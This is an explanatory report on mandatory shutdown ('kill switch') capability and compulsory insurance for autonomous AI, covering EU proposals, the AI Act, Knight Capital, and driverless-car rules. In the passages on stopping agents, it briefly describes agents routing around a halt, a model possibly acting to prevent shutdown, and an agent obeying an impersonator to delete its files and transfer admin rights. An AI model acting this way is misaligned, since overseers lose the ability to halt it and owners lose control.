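# Mandatory shutdown capability and insurance for highly autonomous AI: what they can and cannot guarantee

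## What shutdown and insurance requirements ask for

A shutdown requirement obliges a company that builds or runs an AI system to keep a working way to switch it off. An insurance requirement obliges the company to hold a policy or other fund that will pay the people its system harms. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed both for AI systems that act with little human supervision, but most of these proposals are not law as of early December 2026. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found a binding stopping requirement in seven. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four restrict a service or its use, for instance by suspending the service or revoking a customer's licence.

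Perez uses a scale of autonomy. At the low end, a tool proposes an action and a person approves it. Further up, a system carries out well-defined subtasks alone and hands control back when it meets something unexpected. At the top, it runs continuously, and a person can at most override it. "Highly autonomous" here refers to the upper part of that scale. Systems in this range are usually called AI agents. They take a series of actions with tools, without a human approving each one.

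Suppose a wholesaler asks an AI agent at 6 p.m. to clear three months of unpaid invoices, and gives it logins to the company's mailbox, accounting system and bank. Overnight, the agent matches payments to invoices, writes to late payers, corrects entries that look like errors, and refunds customers who seem to have paid twice. By 8 a.m. it has taken several hundred actions without anyone's approval. If it misread the rule on duplicate payments at 7 p.m., it has had thirteen hours to act on the mistake.

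Two pieces of software did that work. The model produced text, including requests such as "send this email", and an ordinary program that held the logins carried out the requests. Perez emphasizes this division because it shows where a shutdown can work. Whatever the model produces, someone can still stop the program by conventional means, such as closing the account, cutting the connection or revoking the password.

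### What a kill switch switches off

The popular term "kill switch" covers at least six different acts, which differ a good deal in what they leave running. In the table, "inference" means running a trained model to produce outputs or actions, and "model weights" are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

| Act | What it stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
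| Ending one agent's run | The job in hand | The model, other agents, and tasks the agent has already scheduled elsewhere |
| Revoking its credentials | Access to the accounts and tools those credentials opened | The program itself, which may try another route |
| Cutting off a user | All use from one account | Everyone else's use |
| Stopping all inference of a model | Every output from the servers where the halt applies | Copies on other people's hardware, and programs still carrying out earlier instructions |
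| Halting training | Further changes to a model in development | Finished models already in use |
| Deleting the weights | Any later run from those files | Copies held elsewhere |

The wholesaler needs only the top two rows. Even there, an agent may hand parts of its work to other agents, called sub-agents, and stopping the parent does not necessarily stop them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual kill switch for agents in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it. This works only if the credentials were set up that way. Otherwise, someone has to find and stop each sub-agent separately.

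A company that hosts a model for others also has gentler options. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls for running models, describes escalating steps, from slowing a customer's requests to suspending the customer, retiring a version of the model and, in a catastrophe, closing the platform. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still before Congress, likewise treats stopping inference, ending user access, suspending an account and shutting a system down as separate abilities.

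Halting training is the vaguest of the six in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Perez recounts that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it. Deletion is more clearly defined, and US agencies have ordered it before, but it destroys what investigators need to examine.

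### The five steps of a successful stop

A shutdown succeeds only if five steps work in sequence: someone notices the problem, someone with authority decides to act, the command reaches every running copy, the system halts, and the halt leaves things in a safe state. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the shutdown succeeds about 59% of the time.

*Noticing.* In the wholesaler example, no single refund looks alarming, and the staff are asleep. Perez reports that agents in realistic tests seldom resist shutdown and more often drift into a violation through a series of steps that each look sensible. This drift can be detected early. In one experiment he cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. But an agent may take four steps in a few seconds, so such a short warning helps only if it triggers an automatic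 pause. It is also possible to notice trouble without knowing its source. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing whose agents were behind it.

*Deciding.* The best evidence on this step comes from 1,213 incidents of AI harm that Perez took from a public database and had two language models code. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system while the harm was under way. A stop was available but unused in 340 of those. In the other 632, something needed to stop the system was missing, and in 506 cases it was legal authority rather than technology. For agentic systems, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Those 30 are mostly vehicles and robots, and only six are software agents, so the figure is weak evidence about a system like the wholesaler's. Perez also considers the coding of autonomy the least reliable part of the data.

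A person's authority to order a shutdown also needs to be checked when they give the order, because an attacker can exploit a shutdown that anyone can trigger. In a documented case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

*Reaching every copy.* A running agent offers at least six places to intervene, by the same author's count: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control them, and halting one can leave activity going at another. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, says AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres,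 and "you'd have to find all of it". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward while a system stays inside known data centres. Once it has spread, the authorities must first work out which physical machines it is running on, perhaps by tracing its internet address.

An AI agent can be hard to halt. If it loses one tool, it may retry, pick another, or restart on a different server. A capable model may also act to prevent the halt, though that claim needs separate evidence. Much of the problem is simply that many companies have never tried to halt an agent. ITPro reports that the software firm Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The exact figure is uncertain because Kiteworks is a vendor and surveyed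 only a sample, but a large share is plausible.

A shutdown should leave the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm. Stopping it may not be enough. A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt stop can release them, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. A milder example is a wholesaler's AI agent that issues refunds. If the agent is stopped halfway through a batch, the bank may have sent refunds that the accounts don't yet show, and the next person to check the ledger will pay them again. If a developer shuts down the model itself, every business that relies on it for daily work loses it at once.

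A stop that passes all five tests still does not undo what the agent has already done. The emails have gone out, the money has left the account, and customers may have acted on both. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping, because no intervention at any of the six places can reach effects that have left the agent's own environment. Liability law decides who bears the resulting losses.

### Who pays, and what insurance adds

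Under fault liability, which common-law lawyers usually call negligence, a victim must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this caused the harm. A wholesaler might lose such a case if it let its agent issue refunds without any spending limit, but might win if it had set limits and checked them.

Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product, and the victim must prove the defect and the harm it caused. Legal systems differ over whether software counts as a product.

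Strict liability makes defendants pay for harm they caused, whether or not they were careless. Courts and legislatures tend to reserve it for activities that are dangerous no matter how carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives.

All three require proof of causation, which AI makes hard to establish. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, considers a company that adapts a vendor's model with its own data. If harm follows, she explains, someone has to examine the model, the data, the governance around them, and how they interacted. Vendor and customer can agree by contract how to split any damages, but that doesn't help an outsider who has to prove that someone is liable.

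A court award is also worth only what the defendant can pay, and a firm with too few assets to pay it is called judgment-proof. With insurance, the insurer's money is available too. Insurance also puts a price on the risk before anything goes wrong. If the insurer does its job, a company that wants to give an agent unlimited access to its bank account will pay a higher premium than one that caps each payment. Because the insurer loses money when its customers cause harm, it has reason to inspect them, ask for logs, and refuse to cover a firm that has never tested its shutdown mechanism.

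The price has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss times its probability. Expenses cover selling the policy, assessing the risk and handling claims. Capital is the money an insurer holds for worse-than-average years, and the investors who supply it want a return. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers like the wholesaler, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $2 million loss. Expected loss is then $20,000 per customer, and we assume expenses of $6,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year but holds enough money for twenty, which would occur about once in 300 years if claims were independent. Covering the extra ten claims requires $20 million of capital, which at a 10% return costs $2 million a year, or $2,000 per customer. The premium is the sum of the three parts, $28,000.

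If all 1,000 customers run the same model, one fault could produce 200 claims in a single year, even though the long-run average stays at ten. The insurer must then hold $380 million, at a cost of $38,000 per customer, and the premium rises to $64,000 although no customer's own risk has changed. Losses like these, which insurers call correlated, are a large part of why AI is hard to insure.

Another drawback of insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care to prevent a loss when they do not bear its full cost. Suppose the wholesaler discovers that letting its agent keep running will cost customers $100,000, while stopping it will cost the firm $30,000 in lost work. If the firm is liable and uninsured, it will stop the agent. But if a policy pays everything above the first $10,000, letting the agent run is cheaper for the firm, at least until the insurer raises the next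 premium or finds grounds to refuse the claim. A deductible (the share of each loss that the customer bears) of more than $30,000 would restore the incentive to stop the agent. Insurers also limit moral hazard by capping cover and setting conditions on conduct.

The two requirements complement each other. Shutting a system down limits further harm, and insurance pays for harm that happened before the shutdown or because the system was never stopped. A company earning money from an agent has a reason to keep it running, but the prospect of paying for damage gives the company a reason to stop it. Insurance can weaken that second reason if it is badly designed, or strengthen it if coverage depends on a tested shutdown procedure.

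### A duty to be able, and a promise of a result

Both requirements oblige a company to have something, either a shutdown capability or an insurance policy, but they don't guarantee how an emergency will turn out. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require a company to "maintain a technical capability", and a company could comply in full and still notice the trouble too late. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that such a mandate could even do harm by creating "a false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing on safety. This is a prediction about incentives, and he gives no example of it from AI. Under an insurance mandate, if a firm holds the required $10 million policy but causes a $50 million loss, or a loss that the policy excludes,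 the victims will not be fully compensated unless the firm can pay the rest.

Perez gives an example involving a much simpler machine. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. The escalator had a marked emergency button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

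## Europe's proposals for kill switches and compulsory insurance

Long before AI agents were in commercial use, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) recommended both kill switches for robots and compulsory insurance for the damage they cause. Members adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. It created no legal duties. New EU laws normally start with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and Parliament was only asking the Commission to make one.

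### A kill switch in the annex

The kill switch appears in an annexed Charter on Robotics, which consists of ethical codes and model "licences" for designers and users. The designers' licence reads "You should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" and adds that these should be consistent with reasonable design objectives. The main text includes the broader aim that humans should control intelligent machines at all times, but doesn't tie it to a switch. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*, an account of the earlier committee vote, correctly places the switch in a "voluntary ethical conduct code". The Parliament asked the Commission only to take the Charter into account when drafting laws.

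The members' definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so it would have excluded the wholesaler's overnight agent, which is only software. However, the Charter did address how to undo a robot's actions, which a switch can't do. Under the heading of reversibility, it proposed that robots should carry a model of which actions they can undo and how, so that a user could return to an earlier, good state.

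Insurance had a firmer place in the resolution. In the numbered paragraphs, the Parliament called a compulsory scheme "a possible solution" and asked the Commission to study one for specific categories of robot. In its recommendations for the future law, it went further and wrote that a scheme "should be established", perhaps by requiring producers to insure the robots they make. The Parliament modelled the scheme on car insurance, which covers drivers' mistakes, but a robot policy would have to take account of everyone who might be responsible, from the manufacturer to the user.

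A fund would compensate victims whom no insurance policy covered. The Parliament left open whether there would be one fund for all robots or one for each category, and whether contributors would pay a single fee when a robot went on sale or pay throughout its life. A public register would link each robot to its fund by number, so that an injured person could look up who had contributed and what limits applied. In return for contributing, manufacturers and owners might get limited liability. The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause. By 2020 it had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

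### The 2020 draft regulation

In October 2020 the European Parliament sent the Commission a complete draft law in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The draft covers software as well as machines, but it deals only with who pays for harm and contains no duty to build or keep a kill switch.

Autonomous systems make decisions that their software does not fully determine, a legal difficulty Wagner (2021) describes in his analysis of the draft, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Someone hurt by such a decision may have no careless act to point to. The Parliament proposed strict liability for the most dangerous systems and a lighter rule for the rest.

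An autonomously operating system counted as high-risk if it had a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Whether the potential was significant depended on how severe and how likely the harm was, how much the system decided for itself, and where and how people used it. The draft contrasts people in a public square, whom nobody can identify in advance, with hospital patients who have agreed to an operation involving an AI system.

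To fall under the strict regime, a system had to meet this definition and also appear in an annex. The Parliament adopted the annex blank, so the regime would initially have applied to no systems. Axel Voss, the member responsible for the file, had listed five entries in his May draft report, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020): drones, vehicles at the two highest levels of automation, autonomous traffic-management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous cleaning machines for public places. The final text left the Commission to fill the list and review it at least every six months.

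Once a system was on the list, its operator would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, except in cases of force majeure (events beyond anyone's control). The operator could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted on its own. The draft distinguished between the frontend operator, who benefits from the system's use and has some control over the risk, and the backend operator, who continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. A victim could claim the full amount from either, and the two would then divide it according to how much control each had. Both would have to carry enough insurance to cover the compensation set by the regulation.

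For a system that was not on the list, liability would still depend on fault, but the law would presume it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent had caused a loss of a kind the regulation covered. The wholesaler could escape liability by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. The firm would struggle to prove the monitoring, because it had let the agent run unwatched overnight. The draft did not make this defence depend on whether the firm could have stopped the agent.

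### Forty people under one cap

The draft capped what an operator of a high-risk system would have to pay at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If several people were harmed by the same operation of the same system, and their combined compensation exceeded the cap, each person's payment would shrink in proportion.

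Suppose an autonomous cleaning machine, of a type on the list, drives into a market queue and injures forty people. Thirty have minor injuries and lose €20,000 each in medical bills and wages. Nine lose €200,000 each. One can never work again and loses €1.6 million. The total is €4 million, twice the cap, so everyone gets half:

| People injured | Loss per person | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
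| 30 | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| 9 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| 1 | €1,600,000 | €800,000 |

The average payment is €50,000. If the machine had hit only the most badly injured person, that person would have received the full €1.6 million. Because there were thirty-nine other victims, that person receives €800,000 less, although the injury and the operator's conduct are the same in both cases. Under Voss's original cap of €10 million for death and injury, all forty would have received full payment.

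The Parliament's reason for the low cap does not apply to this accident. According to the draft's explanatory notes, the cap could be well below the one in product liability law because the regulation dealt with harm to a single person from a single operation. But the rule on proportional cuts exists for operations that harm several people. The cap is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 resolution, in which members insisted that a future law should not restrict compensation for injury merely because a non-human agent caused it.

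The forty victims might recover more through product liability law or contracts, since the draft left those claims intact. The draft also encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds when the damage from a disaster far exceeded the caps. This was weaker than the 2017 proposal for a fund to back the insurance scheme, and victims could not have counted on a temporary fund being set up.

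The cap appeals to insurers because it limits compensation for one accident to €3 million, but it doesn't limit how many accidents happen at once. If a faulty update sent 500 cleaning machines into crowds on the same morning, each machine would probably count as a separate operation with its own cap, and compensation could total €1.5 billion. The draft also gave injured people thirty years to sue, so an insurer could face claims on a policy long after it had stopped selling that kind of cover.

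### Could insurers price the risk?

Compulsory insurance works best when many similar customers face a well-defined risk and insurers have enough past claims to price it. "High-risk AI" groups together drones, traffic systems and anything else the Commission might add. Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, argued in a later position paper that the prerequisites for compulsory AI cover were "far from being met", and called the idea counter-productive. It said insurers need the freedom to study each technology and decide how to cover it. Although the federation speaks for companies that don't want governments to dictate their contracts, it was opposing a law that would have forced customers to buy its members' products, which suggests that the members doubted they could sell such policies at a sensible price.

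*Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* (Faure and Li, 2022) gives the fullest scholarly criticism. Faure and Li argue that the main reason to make insurance compulsory is the risk that a defendant will be unable to pay damages. That risk might arise when a small firm runs a fairly ordinary system, but not when a wealthy company runs a dangerous one. They therefore want the duty to insure to depend on evidence, for each technology, of possible insolvency. Their example is recruitment software, which the proposed AI Act classifies as high-risk but which is unlikely to bankrupt anyone. The example is weaker against the Parliament's draft, which defines high risk in terms of random harm, but the distinction between danger and inability to pay applies to both proposals.

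Faure and Li also warn that a duty to insure can turn insurers into licensing authorities. If no insurer will cover a type of system, nobody may lawfully use it, even if regulators consider it safe enough. They would accept other proof that an operator can pay, such as bank guarantees, a company's own reserves, or pools in which operators share losses. They note that BP had no insurance cover for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but could pay enormous sums from its own resources. The Parliament's proposal made a limited allowance for such alternatives by letting existing "voluntary corporate insurance funds" satisfy the duty if they were large enough.

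They also worry that requiring every operator to insure would raise costs, since several might be liable for the same system. They would require insurance only from the party that controls the activity and let its insurer recover money from the others. They do not think compulsory insurance requires a cap on liability. The law could require €2 million of cover and leave the operator liable for everything above it. After the cleaning-machine accident, the insurer would pay the first €2 million and the operator would owe the other €2 million, which the victims would receive if the operator had it. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, raises a different problem, that the draft does not conclusively settle the responsibility of manufacturers.

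Voss had argued for compulsory insurance in May 2020, before these criticisms appeared. He wrote that insurers were already developing products for new technologies one area at a time, despite the lack of past claims, and that the market would find a solution if a new kind of cover became necessary. By October, the Parliament was less confident. It acknowledged in its resolution that missing data make it hard for insurers to design products, and that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably lead to one-size-fits-all policies at disproportionate prices. It still kept the insurance requirement, and asked the Commission to work with insurers on better data and models.

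The dispute was partly about timing. A closed list could have started with one or two technologies that insurers already understood, and a new entry would have taken effect only six months after the Commission adopted it. This partly addresses the objection about undefined risks. But the draft did not require insurance to be available for a technology to be listed, which is the condition Faure and Li consider essential.

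### What became law

The Commission never proposed the Parliament's regulation, but a stop function became law in the AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to watch for anomalies and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

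This is much stronger than the line in the 2017 Charter, since it is a legal duty and covers the state the system is in once it stops. A person must still notice the trouble and decide to act. The duty also applies to a particular system in use, so a company can comply without being able to reach every copy of the model inside it. "High-risk" has a different meaning in the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that chases unpaid invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

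No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, Armangau reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that the Commission wanted to give companies more time, and that experts and members of the Parliament regretted the retreat. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the duties that now start on 2 December 2027, and says the delay is meant to allow time to prepare technical standards, guidelines and national authorities. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

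The EU dealt with compensation separately, by revising its Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states must put the new version into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, makes it easier for victims to prove a defect when the technology is very complex, and sets no ceiling on compensation. But it protects individuals rather than companies and does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a business that lost money through the wholesaler's agent. It also does not require manufacturers to have insurance.

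The Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. It did not require insurance either, but it provided for a review after some years of whether strict liability and insurance were needed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which also ended the planned review. That July the European Parliament published a study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), whose history of European technology regulation since 2017 is titled "a great reversal". According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, the study concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and that the EU should create a dedicated strict-liability regime for it.

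As of early December 2026, EU law does not impose a general duty to insure AI systems, and the July amendments did not create one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the amendments' main effects as later deadlines, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. Separate insurance duties apply to some machines, notably motor vehicles. If the cleaning machine falls outside those duties, the forty people in the market queue can still sue for their €4 million, but collecting it depends on the defendant's assets and any insurance it chose to buy.

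## Automated trading and driverless cars: rules already in force

Rules like those the European Parliament proposed already apply to two kinds of autonomous system. In the EU, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its orders at once. In California, a company that runs driverless cars must prove it can pay for the injuries they cause. Trading programs and driverless cars can do far fewer things than an AI agent, but they also act without a person approving each move, and both have failed publicly.

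### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

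The program was an order router, which took in a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old routine in the router, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Two years later the firm moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still stopped when it should.

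In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. Orders for the scheme carried a marker that had once switched on Power Peg and was now meant to switch on the new code. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked the work. On the eighth server, the marker still started Power Peg.

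At about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once the market opened, the eighth server began processing 212 customer orders. Without the counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. It generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second and about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

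Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight took on unwanted positions that morning at an average rate of more than $2 million a second, so even an attentive person ready to press a stop button would have been far too late to keep the account within its limit.

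The technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, although one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. In terms of the five steps of a successful stop, people noticed the problem within minutes, but nobody decided to stop the router.

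### A rule that Knight was already under

Knight was already subject to the US market-access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), which had begun to apply about a year earlier. The rule requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and any order that looks erroneous or duplicated. It does not mention a kill switch. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, this certification is based on periodic testing of the controls.

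Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the SEC found that the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake but still counted it as a violation.

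Knight had already had a somewhat similar failure in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million at Monday's market open. The firm fixed that system but did not check its others for similar weaknesses.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The payment was under 3% of the $460 million the firm had lost by trading. If the risk of such a loss did not lead Knight to have a second technician check the servers, it is hard to believe that a larger fine would have. Knight more likely went without the check because nobody there thought the failure was possible, and an annual certificate does little about a risk that nobody has thought of.

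### What the EU's kill function does

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every exchange or other venue they are connected to. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise they could not stop one faulty program without stopping all the others.

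In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that a firm with several trading systems may use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button. The firm must still be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately and with one decision.

Cancelling orders does nothing about trades that have already gone through. At Knight there were 4 million of those, and the loss came from the positions they left behind. The EU regulation therefore surrounds the kill function with other controls, several of which match a specific failure at Knight:

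| What went wrong at Knight | What the EU regulation requires |
|---|---|
| A technician missed one server and nobody checked | A person designated by senior management reviews each material change before it goes live |
| Staff did not read 97 warning e-mails | Monitoring systems raise alerts within five seconds of the event |
| The $2 million limit did not block any orders | The firm automatically blocks orders that would breach its own risk limits |
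| The router went on filling completed orders | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect | The firm has a written policy on using the kill function and arrangements for shutting systems down |

The automatic controls matter more than the switch because a block or an automatic cut-off can act before a person has read an alert. Even if an alert appeared after only five seconds, about 7,400 trades would already have gone through at Knight's pace.

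The regulation also requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions" and to have other ways to manage the orders and positions that remain. After a shutdown, a firm that has bought shares and promised to sell others may still need to trade to get back to a safe state, meaning a set of holdings it can afford.

Before using a new algorithm, firms must check in a separate test environment that it behaves as intended, keeps working in a stressed market, and can be switched off under those conditions if necessary. When they put it into use, they must limit the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes, and the number of venues it uses. Each year, they must test their shutdown and continuity arrangements. They must also run stress tests at twice the highest message volume and twice the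 highest trading volume of the previous six months, and show that their controls, including the kill function, can withstand the load. Internal auditors, where a firm has them, check the resulting report, and senior management must approve it.

The rules have not produced uniform practice. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms applied their automatic limits. Most firms had them, but according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), firms often set and govern them differently, and their practices are "not always robust". In the briefing, which is not binding, ESMA asks for "hard blocks" that a trader cannot override, even by cutting a blocked order into smaller pieces. It also asks firms to catch loops by checking the running total of child orders against the parent order, a check that Knight's router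 had lost in 2005.

In the briefing, ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change in how a model behaves without anyone having tested the result. It lists retraining a machine-learning component and changing the logic of a kill switch among the reasons to test again. ESMA expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The wholesaler in the earlier example could do this by shutting down the program that holds its agent's passwords. Retesting after changes to the model would be much harder, because the wholesaler may not know when the vendor has made them.

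### Who pays when a driverless car hits someone

Knight lost $460 million of its own money. A driverless car can injure strangers, so the rules for these cars also cover compensation.

California's Vehicle Code requires a manufacturer that tests driverless cars on public roads, or offers them to the public, to show that it can pay $5 million in damages. It may do so with an insurance policy, with a surety bond (a promise by a financial company to pay if the manufacturer does not), or with proof that it can cover the sum itself. Faure and Li recommended similar options to European lawmakers. The company remains liable for damages above $5 million. But the required amount is the same whether a company has one car or a thousand, so for a large fleet the protection comes mostly from the operator's own wealth and any extra insurance it chooses to buy.

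The California rule helps victims once they have won a case, while Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes it easier to win one. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people it injures, including the person who was using the car. Victims have to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer.

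This order of events shifts the hardest part of the dispute from the victim to the motor insurer. An injured person is badly placed to argue with a manufacturer about why a perception system missed a pedestrian. The insurer has lawyers and engineers, deals with the same manufacturers repeatedly, and has a financial reason to find the fault, since it otherwise bears the cost.

The Act lets insurers exclude the insured person's own injuries from a policy if the injuries resulted from software changes that the policy prohibits, or from failing to install an update that he or she should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still compensate other victims, but can then recover the money from the policyholder. In Britain, compulsory motor cover for injuries has no upper limit, so if a self-driving car hurt forty people in a market, the insurer would owe them full compensation, whereas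 the forty people hit by the cleaning machine would have received half under the European Parliament's draft.

The British rule has hardly been used so far, because it applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have its full authorisation scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

### A stop in the wrong place

SAE International's J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, defines a car's safe state, or "minimal risk condition", as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, but at level 4, the level robotaxi companies claim, the car must reach this condition by itself.

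The definition leaves open where the car stops. Pulling off the road qualifies, and stopping in the lane may too. Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has spent four years arguing for a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in live traffic to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

He wrote this after a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes and stayed there.

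The cars were following a safety procedure. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. These requests are normally rare, but that Saturday the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. If, for example, staff could answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrived, 200 cars would be waiting after twenty minutes, and the last to join the queue would wait ten minutes for an answer. The real figures are unknown because Waymo later declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

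The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, but in at least 63 cases someone had to go and retrieve it. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing is almost certainly a count of stops, because Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city.

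The SFCTA reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City officials also complained that the company was slow to reply, taking almost an hour in one case.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It directed its cars to pull over and park rather than stop where they were, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. That response depended on the cars continuing to drive for a while. An emergency order to switch off every car at once would have been a shutdown in the literal sense, but it would have left hundreds more vehicles standing in the road.

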